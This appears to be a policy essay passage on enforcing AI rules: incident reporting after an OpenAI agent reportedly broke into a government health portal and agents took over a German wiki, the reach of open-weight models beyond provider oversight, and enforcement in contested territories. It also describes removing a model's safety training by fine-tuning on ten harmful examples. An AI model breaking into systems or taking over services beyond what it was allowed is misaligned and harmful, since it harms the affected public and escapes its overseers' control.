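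Nearly all of this was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies could decide whether to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences. It also reports that the agent broke no current law, but that is less certain, since several Australian experts wanted a prosecution and Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the law had been broken.

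OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate, since it wants to do business in Australia and the breach was already public. It has been less forthcoming elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

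A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the Australian delay. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that period, the law would have to require developers to search their own records. OpenAI now reports spending more than $500,000 a day on such a search, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 chips.

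The search also works only if the records still exist. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs of customers' requests for 30 days, and it lets some customers opt out of having their content stored. If a customer's agent had broken into the portal, those logs could have been deleted before anyone looked.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said AI companies would have to report incidents, but the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that can penalise companies for reporting late or refusing independent tests. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare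 breach* (2026) describes a possible criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. Legislation is due in 2027.

The wording of that legislation will matter because the agent that entered the portal was not a deployed product. A law limited to publicly available models would not have applied to the incident that prompted it, and neither would the identity rule.

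### Models that run without a provider

A company can enforce rules only on a model it runs. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the company has no account to suspend and no log to inspect. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor such use and concludes that governments would have to fall back on controlling the hardware.

Many models can run on modest hardware. A model needs enough memory to hold its parameters, plus some working space. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. They take up 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The chips cost $200,000 at $25,000 each, or a group could rent them for about $16 an hour. They provide about 1 per cent of the computing power that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese customers without an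 American licence.

One such server, with eight H100s, could run about 250 copies of Kimi K2, each writing 20 tokens a second. The model uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs roughly 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token. At 4 per cent of their peak speed, the eight H100s would produce about 5,000 tokens a second.

Smaller models need even less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

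It is harder to estimate how far these models trail the best hosted ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average, and that a model running on one high-end gaming card could match the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The gap may have changed since. Both estimates rest on benchmark scores, which developers can train small models to do well on, and the gap in a particular skill such as hacking may be larger or smaller than the average. Still, if the delay is a year or less, a government that restricts a dangerous capability in hosted models may have only months before people can run something similar themselves.

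Safety training offers little protection once a model can be downloaded. In a 2023 experiment that Ansari cites, Qi and colleagues largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could have watched for this because the fine-tuning had to go through its own service, but someone who has downloaded a model can do the same thing unseen.

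Territorial limits are harder to enforce once people can download a model. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, gave companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use the versions that handle images. A large European company would probably respect the restriction, since Meta could sue it, but a criminal group could download a copy from someone else.

Groups without a large data centre can also train models. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project described a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who contributed computing power over the internet. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this run used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/20 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/200 of the 10^26 operations in the reporting rule.

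Such a group is therefore far from matching the largest training runs, but better algorithms will help it catch up. Ansari estimates that efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could in about five years match a model that takes 10^26 operations today. Ansari also says the most capable open-weight models were trained with several orders of magnitude less compute than the EU threshold, which looks exaggerated. By the same six-operations rule, Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold.

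Companies can still help enforce rules on open-weight models, because many users would rather pay for a hosted copy than maintain a server. An identity check at those services would deter casual misuse but would do little to stop a small, skilled group with $200,000.

### Public power without public duties

Even where this method works, it gives companies power that people normally expect a government to hold. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. India had not imposed those sanctions, so an American company had in effect applied a European rule inside India. Nayara, a large business with good lawyers, had to sue in Delhi to be heard, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

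A fixed fine can make a provider too strict with small customers and too lenient with the large ones that matter most for the reporting rule. Suppose a regulator fines a provider $10 million for serving a forbidden customer. If an ordinary customer brings in $10,000 of profit, the provider does better to refuse anyone it thinks has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being forbidden. It might turn away hundreds of innocent customers to avoid one forbidden one. But a developer that brings in $35 million of profit is worth keeping even if the fine is certain. Fines that rise with the size of the customer's contract would reduce this problem.

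Providers can also have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers while building or investing in models themselves. If they had to inspect their customers' training runs, they would learn a lot about competitors. Heim and colleagues partly address this by limiting the scheme to very large users and to information that providers mostly hold already. This protects most users' privacy, but the scheme would still cover the providers' competitors, because they are among the very large users.

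Wu's description of industry as a third regulator understates this difficulty, because voters can't remove a cloud company and courts seldom review its decisions as they would a government's. Legislators could require a provider that cuts off a customer under an AI rule to give reasons, offer a quick, independent appeal and publish how often it uses the power. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms, though it is unclear how far this covers AI services.

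A provider may need to suspend a user without warning and explain later, because a warning could give someone who is designing a pathogen time to destroy evidence or move to another service. These emergency suspensions could be set to expire after a few days unless a public authority confirms them, but that protects customers only where an authority is willing to review the decision. When a company in California suspends a user in Kenya on the orders of a third country's government, the user may have no right to be heard in any of the three countries.

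## Territory that the recognised government does not control

Almost no direct evidence exists on how to enforce AI rules in territory that the recognised government does not control. Nobody has publicly documented a large training run in a rebel-held province or a breakaway region such as Abkhazia. The closest test was in Sudan in February 2024, when mobile networks went down across the country. Industry sources told Reuters that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, had taken over the operators' data centres in Khartoum. Some operators later restored service from Port Sudan, which the army held.

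Planners for such a situation have to reason from other cases. Cryptocurrency mining is the closest match, because it also needs racks of specialised chips and a lot of cheap power. Another case is the fraud centres on Myanmar's borders, which relied on satellite links and paid an armed group for protection. The best precedents for what outsiders can do are older efforts to remove chemical and nuclear weapons from contested places.

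### Recognition and control

The political scientist Thomas Risse uses the term "areas of limited statehood" for places or policy fields in which a government cannot enforce its decisions or has lost its monopoly on force. A government may police its capital well but have no officials in a border province. A government that controls all its territory may still be unable to check what a data centre is computing, which would be limited statehood in one policy field.

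In territory that the recognised government does not control, someone else usually makes the rules. In wartime this is often an armed group, and researchers call its rule rebel governance. Zachariah Mampilly's *Rebel Rulers* (2011) compares groups in Sri Lanka, Sudan and Congo. In the area held by the Tamil Tigers, the Sri Lankan government kept paying for schools and hospitals while the Tigers ran the police and courts.

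In *Rebelocracy* (2016), a study of Colombia's civil war, Ana Arjona found that armed groups governed in very different ways. Some regulated much of daily life, some limited themselves to security and taxes, and some followed no stable rules. Arjona argues that groups which expect to stay have more reason to build an orderly system. If that holds for data centres, a group that expects to keep one for years might honour an agreement about its use, while a group that expects to lose it next month will probably sell the chips.

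A de facto state is a more settled arrangement. In *Unrecognized States* (2012), Nina Caspersen reserves the term for entities that control most of the territory they claim, have built their own institutions, seek independence, have lasted at least two years and lack general recognition. Abkhazia meets this definition, but Taiwan is a less clear case because it has never formally declared independence from China.

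About a dozen states have diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but its government has run the island since 1949 and enforces its own trade law. In June 2025 it put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its export-control list, so Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply them.

Despite the dispute over Taiwan's status, the IAEA kept inspecting the island's nuclear sites after Taipei lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. The agency describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental and relies on an agreement to which the United States is also a party. Inspectors of chip factories could use the same arrangement if China tolerated it, as it has for nuclear material.

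Other recognised governments do not control much of their territory. The Houthis have held Yemen's capital since 2014 and rule most of the country's people. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Libya* (2026) describes two rival entities in Libya, with the one in Tripoli controlling the west alongside armed groups. A BBC study in late 2024 found that Myanmar's military had full control of only 21 per cent of the country.

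### Cryptocurrency mining in Abkhazia

Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and only Russia and a few other states recognise it. Most of its power comes from the Inguri hydroelectric plant, which neither side can run alone. The dam is on land that Georgia controls, and the five generators are on the Abkhaz side, according to Civil.ge's *Abkhazia Rolls out New Crypto-Mining Restrictions amid Power Shortages*. An informal agreement gives Abkhazia 40 per cent of the output.

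Electricity in Abkhazia cost about half a US cent per kilowatt-hour in 2021, according to OC Media's *Abkhazia moves to shut down cryptomining as blackouts escalate* (2021). At that price, a 3.5-kilowatt mining machine cost about $13 a month to run. One unemployed man who bought 50 processors with two friends said they brought in almost $5,000 a month, according to Global Times' *Bitcoin miners face blame for Abkhazia energy crisis* (2021).

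The authorities changed the rules repeatedly. They banned large mines in 2016 and all mining in December 2018, but importing the machines stayed legal, and customs collected about $80,000 in taxes on them in the first half of 2020. The government legalised mining in September 2020, with permits and a fourfold tariff, then banned it again three months later. At first, officers who raided a mine could only switch off the machines and put a paper seal on them, and the owners restarted them once the officers left.

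Abkhazia has banned importing and using cryptocurrency mining machines until the end of 2026. The state utility calculates that almost 13,000 still run every day, Caucasian Knot (November 2026) reports. In March police seized 49 machines that together drew about 162 kilowatts, or 3.3 kilowatts each, according to the news agency Abkhazia-Inform (March 2026). At that rate, 13,000 machines draw about 43 megawatts. *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down ‘All Large Crypto Mining Farms’* (Alper) cites an energy minister's estimate of 40 to 45 megawatts in 2024. If these two rough estimates are close to correct, two years of raids hardly changed the total power draw.

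The ban changed where people mine. The utility says it can no longer find large farms because the machines have moved into private houses, which inspectors may not enter without court permission. Miners also split the ownership of larger farms to stay below the size at which criminal penalties began, according to JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*. In November 2026 customs officers announced two successful raids, one yielding nine machines and the other eleven.

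Abkhazia's energy minister said that yearly electricity consumption had fallen by almost a third, from nearly 3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022 to 2.1 billion, according to Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025). But official figures published by Abkhazia-Inform (April 2026) show that 2.48 billion kilowatt-hours entered the grid in 2025, only about a sixth less than in 2022. Reduced mining may not explain all of that fall, since the utility also installed more than 31,000 meters over the same years. The utility still collected only a little over half of what it billed.

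It is harder to establish who profited besides the miners. The Democracy Research Institute, a Georgian think tank, claims in *Corrupt and occupation aspects of energy crisis in Abkhazia* (2021) that de facto officials and police took a share, but it offers no evidence. When the authorities found a large crypto-mining farm in an abandoned mining village, people on social media attributed it to someone close to the president, while the interior ministry named two local residents, according to JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia; owner said to be "influential person"*.

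Russia bore much of the cost. It supplied 720 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, some of it free. Mining at 43 megawatts around the clock would use 377 million kilowatt-hours a year, about half of that amount. Russian limits on supply also seem to have driven the raids. One mine owner told OC Media in 2021 that there would be "no hunt for miners" if Russia did not provide the electricity.

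Abkhazia has little room to refuse Russian conditions. Its utility says that replacing the free power at commercial prices would cost 3 to 3.5 billion roubles a year, more than the 2.5 billion it collects from all its customers, according to Interfax's *Абхазия закупила в ноябре в России почти 10 млн кВт.ч электроэнергии*. Moscow could therefore probably have an AI data centre in Abkhazia shut down. Most of the world considers Abkhazia part of Georgia, but Georgia could shut the centre down only by stopping the dam and losing its own 60 per cent of the power.

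Enforcement was also dangerous. In December 2024, one member of parliament shot another dead while the legislature was considering a full ban. Eyewitnesses told JAMnews that the two sides had been arguing over whether to exempt small hydroelectric plants, but Benson considered the motive unclear (*Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side*, 2024).

Forty-three megawatts is almost enough to power 32,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 operations, which would fall under the reporting rule. A territory of about 240,000 people with a failing grid supplied that much electricity, and much of it went to mining machines its government had banned. But these machines cannot train models, and each works independently, so their owners lose little by scattering them across balconies and garages. Spreading a large training run over thousands of houses with ordinary internet connections would impair it much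 more.

A finished model can run on a server with eight H100s, which draws about 11 kilowatts, as much as three or four cryptocurrency mining machines, and can serve users from a garage. Abkhazia's experience suggests that a de facto authority might notice a large training run but would struggle to enforce the identity rule on small services.

### Free power in northern Kosovo

More than 110 countries recognise Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008, but its government has had limited authority in four northern municipalities where most people are Serbs. Residents there did not pay for their electricity, which cost about €12 million a year, according to RFE/RL. Prishtina Insight reports that customers in the rest of Kosovo paid a 3.5 per cent surcharge to cover the unpaid bills until a court ruled the surcharge illegal in 2017, and that the government later told the grid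 operator to cover the bills from its own revenue.

The miners kept their earnings while other people paid for their electricity. bne IntelliNews' *Free electricity in northern Kosovo allows bitcoin mining to flourish* puts mining's cost to the state budget at about €40 million over three years. Three years of unpaid electricity bills for the whole north come to €36 million, so the €40 million probably includes everyone's heating and lighting.

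Kosovo banned cryptocurrency mining in January 2022 as part of a 60-day energy emergency, according to Fortune (2022). Police had seized nearly 430 machines by 12 January, and took nearly 200 more from the north in April 2023. At 3.3 kilowatts each, those machines drew about 2 megawatts. An official said the northern seizures saved the state about €2 million a year, according to bne IntelliNews. That implies a price of at least 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible.

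The raids left the free power in place, so mining was still profitable. A later agreement addressed the free power by making Elektrosever, a company owned by Serbia's state utility but licensed by Kosovo, responsible for the north's consumption from January 2024. Periskopi's *Mystery bills* reports that Kosovo's deputy prime minister said more than 20,000 bills went out that month, though some residents said they had received none. RFE/RL's *Kosovo Unplugged* predicted that the bills would hurt mining.

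A company that both sides accept could help enforce an AI rule by reading a data centre's meter and reporting the result to both governments. Neither government would have to give up its claim to the territory.

Even the amount of cryptocurrency mining in Libya is hard to determine. Libyan Express' *Libya’s crypto boom goes underground* reports that individual sites draw 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts, and The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* attributes a similar figure to Prime Minister Abdul Hamid Dbeibah. At that level, each site would use the output of a large nuclear reactor.

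CSIS's *Blame It on the Bitcoin* gives a better starting point, estimating that Libyans mined about 0.6 per cent of the world's Bitcoin in 2021. If the whole network used about 100 billion kilowatt-hours that year, Libya's share was roughly 70 megawatts. Libyan Express also says that mining took up to 2 per cent of the country's electricity, which would be up to 80 megawatts if average supply was 4,000 megawatts. The two estimates are close enough to rule out the larger claims.

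Public anger about blackouts gave Dbeibah a reason to prefer the larger figures. In June 2026 Libya's utility blamed fuel shortages for the loss of more than 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity, according to Libya Security Monitor's *GECOL warns of an unprecedented electricity crisis amid fuel shotages* (2026). An outside government that relied on a recognised government's account of hidden computing could be badly misled.

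### Myanmar's scam compounds

Criminal groups have built large fraud centres on the Myanmar side of the Thai border, and many of the workers there are victims of trafficking. A militia now called the Karen National Army controls much of the land. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the militia in May 2025, saying that it leased land to the operators, guarded them and sold them electricity.

Much of that electricity came from Thailand, as did the fuel and the internet connections. On 5 February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to five border areas. Within weeks the militia had released about 7,000 people. But the compounds that stayed open bought diesel generators and dishes for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. In October an AFP investigation found new buildings going up and dishes covering the roofs of some compounds. SpaceX then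 said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres.

China had achieved more on its own border in 2023. It pressed the local militias to hand over suspects and appeared to tolerate an offensive by rival armed groups that had promised to destroy the scam centres. Chinese police said they had received about 41,000 suspects from Myanmar by the end of that year. Some of the business seems to have moved to the Thai border and Cambodia, so it probably shrank less overall than it did near China.

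A satellite link would be enough for a small AI service. A server that produces 5,000 tokens a second sends out only about 20 kilobytes of text a second, far less than one dish can carry. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the operator could download a 500-gigabyte open-weight model in about 11 hours. After that, cutting the link would stop the service to distant users, but people at the site could still use the model.

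Generators would help a large cluster much less. Each day, a 45-megawatt data centre running on diesel would burn roughly 280,000 litres, or about nine tanker lorries of fuel, while a single eight-chip server needs about 70 litres. Thailand's fuel cut would probably have stopped the data centre but had little effect on the server.

### Working through the recognised government

An outside government that wants an AI rule enforced in such places can start by asking the recognised government for its consent, which makes an inspection or a removal lawful. Syria and Libya both gave up chemical weapons this way during civil wars.

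Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syrian forces took them to the port of Latakia, and foreign ships carried them away. The last shipment left on 23 June 2014, and an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea.

Fighting kept inspectors away from two of the 23 declared sites that autumn. Syrian personnel filmed one of them, near Aleppo, for the inspectors, using sealed cameras that recorded the time and position. Inspectors could check a data centre in a war zone similarly, by having local staff film the serial numbers on the racks.

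The operation removed only what Syria had declared. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 the new authorities found mustard gas and shells that he had never declared. By 2016 rival governments were competing for control of the country and Islamic State held the city of Sirte. The UN-backed government in Tripoli asked for help disposing of the last 500 tonnes or so of chemicals. The Security Council agreed in July, a Danish ship collected them from the port of Misrata at the end of August, and a German plant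 had destroyed them by January 2018.

A similar convoy could carry away a large cluster. The 32,000 H100s in the earlier examples would fill 4,000 servers weighing about 520 tonnes in total. But the removal from Libya worked because the armed groups in Misrata supported the government that had asked for it. If a hostile militia had held the port, Tripoli's request would still have made the operation lawful, but it would not have been enough to get the cargo out.

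### A pledge from the armed group

Outsiders can also deal directly with the group that controls the territory. The Swiss organisation Geneva Call has done so since 2000. Only states can join the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so Geneva Call offers armed groups a Deed of Commitment with similar terms. More than 50 groups have signed it, promising to give up the mines, report on their progress and accept visits from monitors. Under the deed, signing does not change a group's legal status. The canton of Geneva keeps the signed copies.

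Geneva Call believes most signatories have kept the main promise. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed about 20,000 mines by January 2019. The evidence for this is fairly strong because monitors watched the explosions. It is harder to prove that a group has laid no new mines. After the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) signed, Turkey blamed it for a mine that killed Turkish soldiers in 2009, but a Turkish general later stood trial because his own troops had laid the mine.

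Under an AI version of a landmine agreement, a militia might promise to let monitors read the meters at a data centre and to keep unvetted users off its machines. Monitors would find violations harder to detect than with landmines, which leave craters and victims. They could see the chips, but they could learn who was using a model only from logs that the militia could edit.

The militia would also have much more to lose by keeping its word than most armed groups do when they give up landmines. Those groups often lose little, and many have wanted to stop injuring their own supporters. At $2 per chip-hour, 32,000 H100s bring in about $1.5 million a day. An outsider might have to pay the militia, let it earn money from approved tenants, or threaten something it values more than that income.

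Domestic law can prevent such talks. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping listed terrorist organisations, even by training them to resolve disputes peacefully. The PKK was one of the groups in that case. A government that wants pledges from armed groups may first need to exempt the negotiators from its own terrorism laws.

### Cutting off supplies

If nobody in the territory will help enforce the rules, outsiders can put pressure on its suppliers. The broadest precedent is Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups through criminal law, border checks and export controls. The duty falls on states, so nobody has to recognise or negotiate with the groups.

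The resolution does not specifically mention AI chips, and its committee cannot punish states that do too little to implement it. More than 180 states have reported on their laws, but these reports are poor evidence of what customs officers do. A similar resolution on chips would need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China.

Chips come from few suppliers, which gives regulators a small number of companies to act on, but export rules do not always match who controls a territory. American rules place Crimea and the occupied Donetsk and Luhansk regions under a separate embargo, but treat Libya as one country regardless of who governs each part. Applications to export chips to a hospital in Tripoli and to a warlord in the east therefore start in the same legal category, and officials have to check the buyer to tell them apart.

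Cutting off energy works faster and harms more people. Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, passed a law to promote cryptocurrency mining in 2018 and ran its power station on Russian gas that it did not pay for. One mining company there claimed a capacity of about 40 megawatts, according to RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*. In December 2024, the paper urged Ukraine's allies to cut off the cheap energy. The gas stopped on 1 January 2025 because Ukraine had let a transit contract with Russia expire. Within days, most of Transnistria's factories had closed and many homes had no heating.

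If an area's electricity were cut off to stop a data centre, the data centre would keep running on its own generators while neighbours without generators lost power. Satellite companies can be more selective because they can switch off individual dishes, as SpaceX did in Myanmar. But they can act only on what they know, and SpaceX announced its action months after the compounds had turned to Starlink.

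### The Soviet warheads

A government can also suddenly lose control of machines that it lawfully held. The largest precedent is the collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991, which left nuclear weapons in Russia and three other countries. Those three gave their weapons up to Russia.

| Country | Long-range warheads in 1991 | Last one left |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | June 1996 |
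| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 | November 1996 |

The Russian army first moved several thousand smaller battlefield weapons, which were the easiest to steal or use. All of them were in Russia by May 1992, before most of the bargaining over the larger weapons began.

Ukraine bargained hardest. In a January 1994 agreement with Russia and the United States, Russia promised fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads, and the United States advanced Russia $60 million to begin the fuel deliveries. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. In December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, which will make it harder to persuade the next holder to accept a promise instead of something it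 can keep.

Kazakhstan also had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a poorly protected warehouse. American teams packed it and flew it to Tennessee in November 1994, and the United States paid roughly $25 million in compensation.

Ukraine could bargain because no single party held everything needed to use the weapons. Moscow had the launch codes, Ukrainian soldiers guarded the sites, and Russian factories made the spare parts and serviced the warheads. Both countries claimed the valuable uranium inside them. Ukraine could not readily fire the warheads, but it could stop them from leaving. Russia could not let them decay, and taking them back by force would have had unacceptable consequences.

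### When a state with a large data centre breaks up

Control over a data centre can divide along similar lines. Its owner, the host government and the chip supplier can settle most of what follows before a crisis:

| What to establish | Who may hold it after a break-up | What the holder can do | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | The developer or operator, from abroad | Make stored models unreadable | Keep the keys outside the country and name who may withdraw them |
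| Power | Whoever holds the substation and the fuel depot | Stop the chips, at once or when the fuel runs out | Map the power lines and record how long the generators can run |
| Spare parts | The chip designer and server makers | Let the cluster decay | Register serial numbers and end service if control changes |
| Legal title | The owner, its lenders and one or more governments | Sell, insure or claim compensation | Name a foreign court and a method of valuation in the contract |

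A developer abroad can withdraw the decryption key for a stored model within seconds, but a model already running is unencrypted in the chips' memory unless the hardware protects it. Withdrawing the key therefore works best if someone also cuts the power. Withdrawing every key could destroy hospital or tax records on the same site, so the operator should keep separate keys for models and public data.

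Governments can also move public data abroad before they lose control of territory. A few days before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government data move to foreign clouds, and Amazon helped transfer more than 10 petabytes. Estonia keeps copies of important records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 treaty that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's.

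A recognised government that has lost control of a data centre may still run the grid that powers it. This gives the government some leverage, as long as it is willing to black out the surrounding district.

Refusing to supply spare parts or repairs would weaken a captured cluster only slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year. A cluster of 32,000 chips would have about 29,000 left after one year and 24,000 after three, and those 24,000 could still perform 10^26 operations in 119 days. Many faults need only a restart, so the real decline would probably be slower.

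**Legal title.** A court ruling on who owns the machines in a captured data centre will not remove the soldiers holding it, but it affects who will insure the site, rent computing power from it or buy its chips. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, and Russia later declared the plant its property. Ukraine's state company still claims it. Ukrainian staff kept the plant running under occupation, and IAEA inspectors have been there since September 2022 without accepting Russia's claim. Inspectors could likewise work at a captured data centre without accepting the occupier's claim to own it. Control of such a site may depend as much on the technicians who know the passwords as on physical access.

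### Where chips differ from weapons

Removing the Soviet warheads took almost five years, but someone can copy a 500-gigabyte model over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in about seven minutes, or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. In an emergency, protecting the models should therefore come before recovering the chips, just as the battlefield weapons were removed before the missiles.

Whoever holds the chips can also make money from them. If running costs take half the income, 32,000 H100s would earn a profit of about $280 million a year, more than the minimum the United States promised Ukraine for dismantling its missiles. The new holder would find lawful tenants as well as dangerous ones, and it could reasonably object to giving up the chips on the grounds that a country in ruins needs the computing power. An agreement might leave the chips in place but have inspectors read the meters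 and limit how many chips any one tenant can rent.

Outsiders may not be able to rely on a captured cluster becoming obsolete. Its chips would lose resale value each year, and it would fall behind the best data centres elsewhere. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate Ansari estimates, the same chips could within five years train models that they could not train when the militia seized them.
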